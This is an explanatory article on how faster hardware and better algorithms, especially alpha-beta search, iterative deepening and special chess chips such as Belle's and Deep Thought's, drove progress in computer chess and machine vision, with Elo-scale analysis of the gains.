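# Faster hardware and better algorithms in computer chess and machine vision

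## Background: how chess and vision programs use computing power, and how progress is scored

Computer chess and machine vision are two of the oldest branches of artificial intelligence. A vision program extracts information from images, such as where the edge of an object runs or what the object is. Both chess and vision programs improved for decades while computers kept getting faster. When a chess program from 2020 beats one from 1990, the winner normally runs on a much faster computer, and its programmers also had thirty more years of ideas to draw on. How much of the improvement is due to the faster computer depends on what a program does with extra speed and, less obviously, on the scale used to measure the improvement.

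### Looking ahead in chess

Each legal move in a chess position leads to a new position with its own legal moves. Programmers call this branching structure a game tree, in which the positions are nodes and the moves are branches. A ply is one move by one player, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two plies.

In principle, a computer could play perfectly by following every branch to the end of the game. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), showed that there are too many branches for any computer to do this. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and a game of forty moves gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

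A program therefore has to stop after a few plies and estimate who stands better. Its evaluation function makes this estimate by scoring the position without looking further ahead. Shannon's example gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The king counts 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. The score is White's total minus Black's, so a positive score favours White.

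The program then works backwards from these scores by a rule called minimax. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth the minimum of its three outcomes. In Shannon's example those minima are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1, the largest. A deeper search alternates between minimum and maximum in the same way, ply by ply.

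Depth matters because the evaluation function's estimates are crude, and searching further replaces some of them with calculation. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, White is a queen ahead for one ply, and an evaluation function applied at that moment gives a wildly wrong score. Shannon wanted programs to score only quiet positions for this reason.

The number of positions a chess program must search grows exponentially with depth. With 30 moves at every node, a search of four plies ends in 810,000 positions, one of five plies in about 24 million, and one of six plies in 729 million. A computer that handled a million positions per second would finish these searches in under a second, 24 seconds and about twelve minutes. Searching one more ply takes thirty times as long, or requires a computer thirty times as fast. Alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot change the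 final choice, makes this factor much smaller, but the growth stays exponential. A programmer can also use extra speed to evaluate each position more carefully. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) point out in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that most programs balance search depth with careful evaluation.

### Passing a filter over an image

A digital image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one small square, or pixel. Much of classical machine vision consists of passing filters, which are small grids of weights, over the image. With a three-by-three filter, the program multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, adds the nine products and writes the sum into a new image. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats. Each output pixel therefore depends on a small neighbourhood of the input, which a textbook chapter from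 the University of Washington (2000) treats as the basic idea behind most methods of image processing.

A filter whose three rows all read −1, 0, +1 detects vertical edges. On a patch of even brightness, the products sum to zero. On a patch where the left and middle columns have brightness 10 and the right column has brightness 200, they sum to 570. Filters with other weights pick out horizontal edges or blur away noise. The general operation is called convolution, and according to lecture notes from Columbia University, it covers every linear operation that treats all parts of the image alike.

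A three-by-three filter needs nine multiplications per pixel, so an image of a million pixels needs nine million. Applying the filter to video of that size at ten frames per second takes 90 million multiplications per second, and applying fifty such filters takes 4.5 billion. Doubling the height and width of the image quadruples the total.

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) made a similar calculation for whole programs. He estimated that a vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Doing this for a million points ten times a second requires a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second, an older measure of processor speed).

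A computer that is ten times faster can filter ten times as many pixels in the same time, but in chess it can search only about two thirds of a ply deeper, assuming a full search with 30 moves per node. Filtering ten times as many pixels does not necessarily make a vision program ten times as good.

### Ratings, error rates and solving times

Chess has an unusually good scale for playing strength, the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player leads by d points, then

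expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91.

The University at Buffalo's course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) derive the formula from each player's odds against an average opponent. Suppose one player has odds of 3 to 1 and another has even odds. Dividing the first odds by the second gives the first player odds of 3 to 1 when the two play each other. Taking logarithms turns this division into a subtraction, so only the difference in ratings matters. The number 400 sets the size of a point, so that every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Elo chose it because the US Chess Federation already sorted players into classes 200 points wide, and a lead of one class then gives a score of about 75%.

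Real games fit the formula fairly well. The official table of the International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) gives 0.92 for a lead of about 400 points, slightly above the formula's value. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the statistician Arthur Berg checked the formula against nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2,900. Programs much stronger than their opponents scored somewhat better than predicted. Berg also found that equally rated programs drew between 46% and 84% of their games, with more draws at higher ratings. Progress is harder to measure when most games end in a draw, because an improved program has little room to show its improvement.

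Elo ratings must also have a ceiling, since nothing can play better than perfectly. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, shows how one could estimate it. A program that picked a wrong move 1% of the time in fifty-move games would err about once every two games. If it drew the error-free half against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, it would score 25%, which would put it about 200 points below the perfect player. Felten cites research suggesting a ceiling of around 3600, while Frederic Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, guesses about 4000. The true ceiling is unknown, and ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable, because an Elo rating only has meaning relative to a particular pool of players.

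Image recognition programs have no opponents, so researchers measure the share of a fixed set of test images that a program gets wrong. Felten regards this error rate as the natural measure. It makes comparison across years easier than in chess, provided the test images stay the same. But a percentage point isn't always worth the same amount. Katja Grace writes in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that in machine translation, one more point of accuracy arguably helps users much more when the program is already 90% right than when it is 30% right.

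In other fields, such as Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the natural measure is solving time. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Grace reports a problem that took a 1994 solver 311 seconds and a 1996 solver 0.02 seconds, a speedup of about 15,000 times. A ratio of solving times is convenient because it can be read directly as a factor of computing power, but interpreting it requires a record of how the test was run. Grace could not tell whether the solvers had run on the same computer, so some of that speedup may come from hardware.

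### Exponential computing power, linear ratings

The rating of the best chess programs has risen at a nearly constant rate. Grace puts the rise at about fifty points a year over four decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds a roughly linear trend from 1984 to 2018 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests programs against one another. Computing power grew exponentially over the same period. Felten noted in an earlier post for Princeton CITP that the performance of algorithms did too.

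Frédéric Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, uses the game tree to explain why ratings rise in a straight line as computer speed grows exponentially. Each extra ply multiplies the work, so exponential growth in speed adds plies at a steady rate. If each ply adds about the same number of points, the rating also rises at a steady rate. Prost's figure of 200 points per ply comes from experiments by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Grace quotes an estimate that a program of that era needed about six times the speed to search one more ply. Together these numbers imply about 257 points for every tenfold increase in speed.

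Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso got a similar number by comparing the ratings of 31 chess programs, dating from 1957 to 2019, with the number of positions each program examined per second. A tenfold increase in positions per second was associated with a rating 242 points higher, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

The 88% does not isolate the computer's contribution, because programs and computers improved in the same years and a comparison across history cannot easily separate them. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. Positions per second also reflects both software and hardware, since more efficient code raises it on the same machine. According to Grace, the gains per ply that Ken Thompson found began to shrink above a rating of about 2,000, yet the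 historical line continued well past 3,000, so extra depth of the same kind probably cannot account for all of the improvement.

Whether progress looks linear depends on the chosen scale. Felten points out that exponentiating every Elo rating would keep exactly the same predictions but produce an exponential curve. Felten prefers the ordinary scale because chess officials adopted it long before anyone argued about the pace of AI. The choice matters less than it might seem, though. By the formula above, the 242 points gained from ten times the computing power multiply the odds of winning by only about four, which is still a diminishing return.

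### Splitting the credit

Gains from faster hardware and better algorithms are easy to confuse. In 2008, the best rating on the Swedish list jumped just after the testers moved some programs to a faster computer with four times as many processor cores. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Grace concluded that both changes had produced large gains.

The hardware gain is the improvement from running the same program with more computing power. The software gain is the improvement from running a newer program with the same computing power. Each gain may depend on what is held fixed. For example, if a new program benefits more from a faster computer than an old one does, the hardware gain depends on which program is tested. A crossover experiment, which runs old and new programs on both old and new computers, can reveal this.

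Where nobody has run such tests, researchers often estimate the hardware gain, subtract it from total progress and credit the rest to software. Grace used this method and attributed about half of chess progress to hardware, but warned that the estimates were very noisy. The split depends heavily on how many rating points a doubling of computing power is assumed to add. Suppose ratings rise by 50 points a year and computing power doubles every 18 months. If a doubling adds 60 points, a rule of thumb that Grace found on chess forums, hardware accounts for 40 of the 50 points. If it adds 30, hardware accounts for 20 and software for the other 30.

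The split can be stated in points of performance, as above, or as the factor of extra computing power that would have given the same improvement. This factor depends on how many points each doubling of computing power adds. Suppose a new program is 300 points stronger than an old one on the same computer. If each doubling adds 60 points, the old program would need five doublings to catch up, so the software gain is equivalent to a factor of 32 in computing power. If each doubling adds 30 points, it would need ten doublings, a factor of about 1,000.

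The second unit also works for vision. If an older recognition program needs sixteen times the computing power to match a newer one's error rate, the software gain is a factor of sixteen. Sometimes the older program levels off before reaching that error rate, however long it runs. The gain then can't be expressed as a factor of computing power, but it can still be stated as a difference in error rate.

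## 1950–1975: how alpha-beta pruning turns speed into search depth

### Two ways to limit the search

In 1950, Shannon described two strategies for a chess program that cannot search to the end of the game. A type A program examines every legal move down to a fixed depth. A type B program examines only the moves that look worthwhile and follows some lines further than others.

Shannon expected a type A program to play slowly and badly. Even on a computer that evaluated a million positions per second, a speed Shannon considered very optimistic, it would need more than 16 minutes to look three moves ahead for each side. It would also stop at exactly three moves, even in the middle of an exchange. Chess masters consider far fewer positions. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, one master chose a move after considering 16 lines and 44 positions in all.

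Shannon's type B program has two extra rules. It keeps following a line while a king is in check or a piece is in danger of capture, and evaluates the position only when it has settled. It also gives each move a rough score for how much it deserves attention, with high scores for checks, captures and attacks, and ignores moves with low scores. Shannon saw that if the second rule was too crude, it could discard the strongest move on the board because that move seemed to give a piece away.

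Programmers had tried both strategies by the end of the 1950s. According to UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a type A program on the MANIAC I computer at Los Alamos played a simplified game on a six-by-six board, searched four plies in 12 minutes and beat weak players. A type B program by Alex Bernstein of IBM played full chess on the IBM 704, searched four plies in eight minutes and reached the level of a passable amateur. Bernstein's program considered only seven moves in each position, sometimes leaving out the best one. This reduced the number of positions at the end of a four-ply search from 810,000 to 7^4 = 2,401.

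### The discovery of alpha-beta search

Alpha-beta search saves about as much work as Bernstein's filter without the risk of missing the best move. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, recalled thinking of it in 1956, when Bernstein presented the planned program at a Dartmouth College summer workshop. McCarthy objected on the spot that the program lacked alpha-beta search, but he did not convince Bernstein.

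Several people came close to alpha-beta pruning at around the same time. In a short summary on the Chessprogramming wiki, McCarthy lists Shannon, Alan Turing and Bernstein among those who missed it, and Arthur Samuel, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and himself among those who used approximations to it. He found it striking that so many pioneers had overlooked something that human players do all the time. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin later proved that the method gives the same answer as minimax, as did Alexander Brudno independently in the Soviet Union. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) calls Brudno's 1963 paper the first thorough treatment.

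### The algorithm

During the search, the program tracks two numbers. Alpha is the score that White can guarantee through the moves examined so far, and beta is the score to which Black can already limit White. Alpha starts at minus infinity and rises whenever the program finds something better for White. Beta starts at plus infinity and falls whenever the program finds something better for Black.

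If alpha reaches or passes beta in some position, one of the players already has an alternative earlier in the line that is at least as good. That player has no reason to let the game reach this position, so the program skips the remaining moves there, which programmers call a cutoff.

```
search(position, depth, alpha, beta):
    if depth = 0 or the game is over:
        return evaluate(position)

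    if White is to move:
        best = −infinity
        for each legal move:
            score = search(position after move, depth − 1, alpha, beta)
            best  = max(best, score)
            alpha = max(alpha, best)
            if alpha ≥ beta: leave the loop        (cutoff)
    else:
        best = +infinity
        for each legal move:
            score = search(position after move, depth − 1, alpha, beta)
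            best  = min(best, score)
            beta  = min(beta, best)
            if alpha ≥ beta: leave the loop        (cutoff)

    return best
```

"Depth" is the number of plies still to search, and "evaluate" is the evaluation function. The search function calls itself for every move, with one ply fewer each time. Without the two cutoff lines, it would be ordinary minimax.

### A worked example

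The tree below uses the scores from an example by Marsland. White chooses between moves A and B. Black then has two replies to each, and White has two moves after each reply. The eight numbers are the evaluation function's scores for the final positions.

```
White to move:              A                     B
Black to move:         A1       A2           B1       B2
White to move:        5  4     6  1         9  7     3  2
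```

The program works from left to right. The table gives alpha and beta as the program arrives at each position.

| Position | To move | Alpha | Beta | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | White | −∞ | +∞ | A is worth 5 and B is worth 3, so White plays A |
| After A | Black | −∞ | +∞ | 5, because Black prefers A1 |
| After A1 | White | −∞ | +∞ | 5, the larger of 5 and 4 |
| After A2 | White | −∞ | 5 | The first score is 6, so the program skips the other |
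| After B | Black | 5 | +∞ | 3, because Black prefers B2 |
| After B1 | White | 5 | +∞ | 9, the larger of 9 and 7 |
| After B2 | White | 5 | 9 | 3, the larger of 3 and 2 |

The cutoff comes after A2. Black already has the reply A1, which limits White to 5. After A2, White can get at least 6, so Black will not choose A2. The skipped score is 1, but no other number would change Black's decision. If it were 100, A2 would be even worse for Black, and if it were −100, White would choose the 6 instead.

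The same reasoning covers every cutoff. The program abandons a position only when one player has an alternative at least as good higher in the tree, so no score from the skipped moves can change the value at the top. *The α-β Heuristic* (Edwards and Hart, 1963), a memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), justifies the method this way. Alpha-beta search therefore always finds the same value as a full minimax search to the same depth, whereas a type B program skips moves because they look bad and can be wrong about them.

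### The best case

The savings depend on the order in which the program tries the moves. In the example, it scored seven of the eight final positions. If it had tried B2 before B1, beta would have dropped to B2's value of 3, below the alpha of 5. The program would then have skipped B1 and scored only five final positions. If it had tried B before A and A2 before A1, it would have scored all eight.

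No search can do better than five in this tree, because showing that the value is exactly 5 takes two separate arguments:

- White can get at least 5. This requires one good move for White at each turn, checked against every reply by Black. White plays A, and the final positions are the 5 after A1 and the 6 after A2.
- White cannot get more than 5. This requires one good reply for Black at each turn, checked against every move by White. Black answers A with A1 and B with B2, which leads to the four final positions 5, 4, 3 and 2.

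The position with score 5 appears in both arguments, so the total is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5.

For a search of d plies with b legal moves in every position, White moves on half of the plies, rounded up, and Black on half, rounded down. The first argument multiplies the number of lines by b at each of Black's plies and the second does so at each of White's. The fewest possible final positions are therefore

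b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Edwards and Hart credit this formula to Levin. With three moves per position and four plies, it gives 17 final positions out of 81. In 1975 the computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published what became the standard analysis of alpha-beta search. They proved that it examines exactly the number of final positions given by the formula if every position has b moves and the program always tries the best one first. According to *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994), they also established that no fixed-depth minimax search of such a tree can examine fewer. Some earlier versions of the algorithm had kept only one of the two bounds, and so missed cutoffs that depend on alternatives several plies higher up. Knuth and Moore's version passed both bounds all the way down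 the tree.

Shannon assumed 30 legal moves per position, while later work on chess programs commonly uses 35. With 35 moves, the numbers of final positions are:

| Plies | Minimax | Alpha-beta, best case | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 | 613 |
| 5 | 52,521,875 | 44,099 | 1,191 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 | 21,438 |
| 7 | 64,339,296,875 | 1,543,499 | 41,684 |
| 8 | 2,251,875,390,625 | 3,001,249 | 750,313 |

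At four plies, alpha-beta search can consider all 35 moves in every position for about the same effort as Bernstein's program spent considering seven. At eight plies, it examines only twice as many final positions as minimax does at four. With alpha-beta, Shannon's imagined computer could look three moves ahead in about a twentieth of a second instead of over 16 minutes.

Alpha-beta search reduces the computing power needed by a factor that grows with search depth. The factor is about 600 on a computer that can only manage four plies and about 750,000 on one fast enough for eight. A software gain measured on a slow computer can therefore greatly understate the gain on a fast one.

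### The cost of a bad order

If the program always tries the worst moves first, alpha-beta search may skip nothing and do all the work of minimax. Marsland and Campbell (1982), in *Parallel Search of Strongly Ordered Game Trees*, simulated the cases in between. In what they called a strongly ordered tree, the first move is the best one 70% of the time, and the best move is among the first quarter of the moves 90% of the time. On trees with 24 moves per position and four plies, they counted these final positions:

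| Order of moves | Final positions examined |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,151 |
| Strong | 2,946 |
| Random | 10,425 |
| Minimax, no cutoffs | 331,776 |

Even a random move order saves a great deal of work, but it takes nine times as much work as a perfect order. At three plies it takes only about three times as much, so the penalty for a bad order grows as the search gets deeper.

Random trees are an imperfect model of chess. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025) object in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* that assigning scores independently ignores how positions are related. A winning position usually leads to many other winning positions. They built artificial games with this property and compared alpha-beta search with a related algorithm, Scout. Scout first checks whether a move can beat the best one so far and calculates its exact value only if it can. In very deep trees, the work appeared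 to grow at the same rate per ply for both algorithms, but alpha-beta needed more evaluations by a substantial constant factor.

Chess programs use simple rules to decide which moves to search first. The best answer to a bad move is often a capture, so many programs try captures first, starting with those that take the most valuable pieces. Programs also keep a short list of "killer" moves that have recently caused cutoffs. If capturing a knight refutes one of White's moves, for example, the same capture may refute several others.

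### Iterative deepening and transposition tables

A shallow search provides better clues about which moves to try first. With iterative deepening, the program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out. Each search starts with the best moves from the previous one. Jim Gillogly, who wrote the chess program Tech, coined the term in the early 1970s. David Slate and Larry Atkin introduced a similar scheme at about the same time to better control how long each move took.

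Repeating the search adds little work because the last search is so much larger than the others. If each ply multiplies the work by 5.9, all the earlier searches together add about 20% to the final one. Marsland measured an average overhead of only 5% in one chess program. Early users were surprised that the whole series often took less time than searching directly to the final depth. For this to happen, the program has to use a transposition table to store the best moves it found throughout the tree.

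A transposition table is named after transpositions, which are different sequences of moves that reach the same position. For example, White can advance the c-pawn and then the d-pawn, or the d-pawn first, and reach the same position if Black makes the same reply in between. The table stores each position with its score, the depth of the search that produced the score, and the best move. Mac Hack Six, a program written at MIT in 1967, already had such a table, according to Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991).

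When the program reaches a stored position again, it can reuse the score if the earlier search was deep enough. If that score is only a bound, it can still raise alpha or lower beta. If the earlier search was too shallow, the program searches again but tries the stored best move first. Iterative deepening makes this case very common, because nearly every position in the new search has an entry from the search one ply shallower.

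Marsland and Campbell report that transposition tables improved performance by 25–50% in complicated middle-game positions and often by a factor of five or more in endgames, where few pieces remain and the same positions keep recurring. But the tables take a lot of memory. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calculates that a program searching 100,000 positions per second would need 1.8 gigabytes to store every position it examined in three minutes. In Marsland's 1986 tests, a table with 8,000 entries was already too small at six plies. A program on a faster processor therefore needs more memory to benefit fully from its table.

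With these techniques, chess programs came close to the best case. Plaat and colleagues measured how often a cutoff came from the first move tried. In three strong programs, including the chess program Phoenix, the first move caused more than 90–95% of cutoffs in deeply searched positions. In Phoenix the share fell to roughly 90% near the end of each line, where the table had no entries. They also collected earlier estimates that four chess programs examined 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimum number of positions.

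A search can examine fewer positions than the formula's minimum, because the formula counts a position twice if it is reached by two routes. Plaat and colleagues found that recognising these repeats, called transpositions, made the smallest possible tree about four times smaller in a nine-ply chess search. They also pointed out that programs use the first move that causes a cutoff, even when another move would have caused one with less searching. Programs that seemed nearly optimal could therefore still improve.

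### From speed to depth

The effective branching factor is how much the work multiplies when the search goes one ply deeper. For minimax it equals the number of legal moves, about 35. For alpha-beta search in the best case, two more plies multiply the work by about 35, so each ply multiplies it on average by the square root of 35, or about 5.9.

The growth at each ply alternates between larger and smaller than this average. In the table of best cases above, going from four plies to five multiplies the work by 18, but going from five to six only doubles it. At an odd ply, most of the new positions arise from ones where the program must examine every move, while at an even ply, most arise from ones where one good reply is enough. Good move ordering matters most at even plies, because the program has to find that reply. Plaat and colleagues warn that results from odd depths alone make a program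 look more efficient than it is.

Measurements agree well with the theory. In typical middle-game positions with 35 to 40 legal moves, searching one ply deeper took Belle, a chess computer built at Bell Laboratories, five to six times as much computation. Marsland and Campbell note that this increase is slightly less than expected for perfectly ordered alpha-beta search, and they cite it as evidence that transposition tables are important.

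The link between speed and depth follows directly. Let B be the effective branching factor. A search of d plies takes about c × B^d steps, where c is a constant that depends on the program. Suppose a new computer performs k times as many steps in the same time and reaches a depth of d + x. Then

c × B^(d + x) = k × c × B^d

Dividing both sides by c × B^d leaves B^x = k, and taking logarithms gives

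extra depth x = log(k) / log(B)

With B = 5.9, a sixfold speedup adds one ply and a doubling adds about 0.4. A computer a thousand times faster searches 3.9 plies deeper. Under minimax, with B = 35, the same computer would gain only 1.9 plies. Good ordering thus doubles the depth gained from any increase in speed. If speed doubles every 18 months, a well-ordered alpha-beta search gains a ply about every four years, and minimax gains one about every eight.

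Neither d nor c appears in the result, so a sixfold speedup adds about one ply whether the program was searching four plies or twelve, and each further ply requires another sixfold speedup. This is because the number of legal moves stays fairly constant until late in the game, so extending the search adds branches in about the same proportion at any depth. B varies between positions, so the formula describes an average.

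Code that handles each position twice as fast halves c and adds 0.4 plies, as much as doubling the processor's speed does. An improvement that lowers B also increases the depth gained from every future speedup. Alpha-beta search was the first large improvement of this kind, and later pruning methods lowered B further.

A chess program can use a faster processor to search deeper without any change to its algorithm. The search depth is a number passed to the function, and the same code works for any value. With iterative deepening, the program searches to increasing depths until time runs out, so a faster processor reaches greater depths without anyone having to choose the number. Apart from the transposition table, deeper search needs little extra memory, because the program follows one sequence of moves at a time and only has to store the moves in that sequence.

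Adding processors helps less than speeding up a single one. Cutoffs depend on results from earlier moves, and some of those results are not ready when several processors work at once. Marsland and Campbell consider the simplest arrangement, in which 40 processors each take one of 40 possible first moves. They estimate that this would make the search seven times as fast on average, enough for about one extra ply, whereas a single processor 40 times as fast would gain two.

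## 1970–1997: from Belle to Deep Blue, more speed for the same kind of search

### Chess 4.x and full-width search

Most early chess programmers wanted their programs to choose moves roughly the way people do. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) calls them the emulation camp. A rival engineering camp argued that methods suited to people need not suit computers, and it took the lead in the 1970s.

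Chess 4.0, which David Slate and Larry Atkin wrote at Northwestern University, and its successors, together known as Chess 4.x, did the most to change minds. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for IBM's chess machines, credits one version, Chess 4.5, with first showing that an approach built on hardware speed might work better than imitating human thought. He describes all later chess machines as clones of Chess 4.5 in one way or another.

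Chess 4.x dropped selective search and examined every legal move, which programmers call full-width or brute-force search. This was Shannon's type A strategy with alpha-beta cutoffs added. Marsland and Björnsson (1997) explain in *From MiniMax to Manhattan* that programmers generally abandoned selective search because it often missed good moves, so their programs played poorly. They add that more powerful computers and a better understanding of how much alpha-beta search could skip made it practical to look at every move.

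Full-width search also benefits more reliably than selective search from a faster computer. A selective program whose filter rejects a sound sacrifice will miss it on any computer, while a full-width program will find it once the computer is fast enough to search to the ply where the benefit appears.

Shannon's main objection to type A programs was that they stopped in the middle of exchanges. Quiescence search deals with this by continuing past the program's normal depth but considering only captures. At each step, the side to move either makes a capture or accepts the position's current score, which ends the line. Hsu cites an early measurement by Gillogly in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while four more plies multiply it by up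 to a thousand. The software gain was therefore equivalent to up to 250–500 times as much computing power.

Chess 4.5 also saved time on evaluation. If one side had unexpectedly lost a queen, for example, no positional detail could bring the score back to even, so the program skipped the rest of the calculation. Hsu believes Slate and Atkin were the first to describe this method, called lazy evaluation.

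Chess 4.5 ran on ordinary computers, so its programmers could move it to a faster one. On a Cyber 176 supercomputer, it played at the level of a strong amateur. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) reports that this was more than one class above its level on its usual machine, which was ten times slower. A class in the United States is 200 rating points wide, so the tenfold speedup added more than 200 points with the program unchanged. The programmers kept moving Chess 4.x to newer computers, and it passed a rating of 2,000 in 1979, but by then they had improved the program too.

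### Belle's circuits

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built the chess machine Belle, which started as ordinary software in the early 1970s, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. They later built special circuits for move generation, position evaluation and the transposition table. In *Belle Chess Hardware*, Thompson and Condon (1988) describe speed as the advantage of this hardware.

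A program on an ordinary processor generates moves by going through the pieces one after another. Belle's circuit had a cell for each square of the board, and all 64 cells worked at once. Hsu kept the same basic method in later machines and describes how it finds a capture:

1. Every piece of the side to move sends signals along the lines on which it can capture. The signals pass through empty squares and stop at the first piece.
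2. Each enemy piece that receives a signal is a possible victim. The circuit compares them and selects the most valuable.
3. The victim's square then sends signals outwards in every direction, as though it held a piece that could move in every way.
4. The circuit checks which pieces could have made the matching move in reverse, and selects the least valuable of them as the attacker.

If a pawn can take a queen, the circuit produces that move first. When the search needs another move, the circuit masks the combinations it has already tried and repeats the process. It works out every possible capture to produce just one, which would be wasteful in software but takes a parallel circuit no extra time. It also produces the most valuable captures first, which suits alpha-beta search.

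Belle won the world computer championship in 1980. It searched about eight plies in the middle game and was the first computer to play at the level of a US national master, a rating of 2,200.

### Thompson's depth experiment

Thompson could change Belle's search depth without changing anything else, so he could measure how depth affected playing strength. In the late 1970s he ran two sets of matches between versions of Belle.

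In the first set, each version played twenty games against a version that searched one ply deeper, from three plies against four up to eight against nine. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5½ out of 20 against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, these results correspond to leads of about 240 and 170 points for the deeper searcher. In the second set, versions searching from four to nine plies all played one another, with twenty games for each pair, for a total of 300 games in 15 matches.

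Each match alone was a noisy measurement, so the trend over many matches is more reliable. A player whose true expected score is 20% will often score anywhere from 2 to 6 points in twenty games, and those two scores correspond to rating differences of about 380 and 150 points.

In the experiment, each extra ply added around 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, but less above 2,000. Grace, relying on a book by the chess master David Levy and the computer scientist Monroe Newborn, says the gain began to shrink at about seven plies, while Hsu and colleagues put it at eight in their 1995 overview. Thompson found that Newborn's earlier rule of thumb, 100 points for each doubling of speed, held between four and six plies but overestimated the gain beyond that.

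The figures of 200 points per ply and 100 points per doubling do not quite agree. Searching one more ply took about six times the speed, or 2.6 doublings. At 100 points per doubling, a ply would be worth about 260 points, while at 200 points per ply, a doubling would be worth only 77. Later writers used both figures as Thompson's result, so forecasts based on it can differ by a third.

Newborn later ran a similar study at greater depths and again found that the gains shrank, but Grace found no report of how fast they shrank. Matches between versions of one program can overstate the value of depth. However, Hsu and colleagues say that games against other machines and people later confirmed Thompson's basic slope.

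### Did the historical record confirm it?

Levy and Newborn looked for the same relationship in the history of the best programs. Between 1978 and 1989, the top rating rose by 200 points with each additional ply that faster hardware made possible. They took this as support for Thompson's figure.

Grace finds this implausible. If hardware accounts for 200 points per ply and the total rise was also 200 points per ply, better software contributed roughly nothing in eleven years. The best programs were also rated above 2,000 for most of the period, and Thompson's results predict smaller gains from depth at that level.

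The machine builders' experience supports Grace. Hsu and colleagues report that the predicted slowdown did not appear when faster machines arrived. Two 1980s machines, Hitech and Deep Thought, played well above the level that the Belle curve predicted for their speed. The builders were unsure why, but offered several guesses. Belle's design may not have suited greater speeds. Selective methods had performed badly on the slow computers of Belle's day, but by the late 1980s every top program used them significantly. Programs that search deeper may also need different chess knowledge in their evaluation functions.

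All of these guesses involve changes in design. Thompson's curve describes one program at different depths, so a machine that plays above the curve has probably gained something besides depth. The historical 200 points per ply may well combine a shrinking gain from depth with a growing gain from software. The selective methods also fit the description of scale-adapted software, which helps only, or mostly, on larger computers. They might have shown little benefit in a test on a computer of Belle's era.

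### ChipTest and Deep Thought

Thompson's 1982 paper accelerated the race for more powerful machines, according to *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships*, a tournament report. The event's rules set no limit on hardware. In the mid-1980s the leaders were Cray Blitz, which ran on a Cray supercomputer and searched 100,000 positions per second, and Hitech, a special-purpose machine from Carnegie Mellon University that searched 120,000. Hitech generated its moves on 64 chips, one for each square of the board.

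In 1985 Hsu, then a graduate student at the same university, fitted a refined version of Belle's move generator onto a single chip. It could process up to two million moves per second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips. Thomas Anantharaman, a fellow student, had written a simple chess program that generated moves in software. With Hsu's chip generating the moves instead, the program reached 50,000 positions per second.

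Together with Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk, they turned this combination into a machine, ChipTest, whose parts were worth no more than about $1,000. At the 1986 North American championship, its hardware and software were still full of bugs, and it finished with an even score. By the 1987 championship it was searching 400,000–500,000 positions per second, and it won every game, including one against Cray Blitz.

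The 1987 version was faster than Belle and added the singular extension, which searches a line more deeply when one side has only a single good reply. Hsu devised it after noticing at the 1986 event that two programs played long forced sequences without seeing where they led, so that luck decided who came out ahead. For example, a player with a trapped bishop may delay its loss with a few checks and threats, but has fewer good replies as the line continues. The extension follows the line until the bishop is captured, even beyond the normal search depth. In one game it allowed the machine to announce mate within 19 moves.

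The next machine, Deep Thought, used two processors and searched about 700,000–750,000 positions per second. Its processors had hardly more raw speed than ChipTest's, but better control of the search made them 30% more efficient. The team also gave it a new evaluation function with about 120 adjustable parameters. Programmers had traditionally set such parameters by hand, but the team tuned them automatically using 900 games between masters, assuming that a master's chosen move usually leads to a better position than the rejected moves. The resulting function was about as good as the hand-tuned ones in Hitech and Cray Blitz, but the builders thought it was still worse than those of the best commercial programs.

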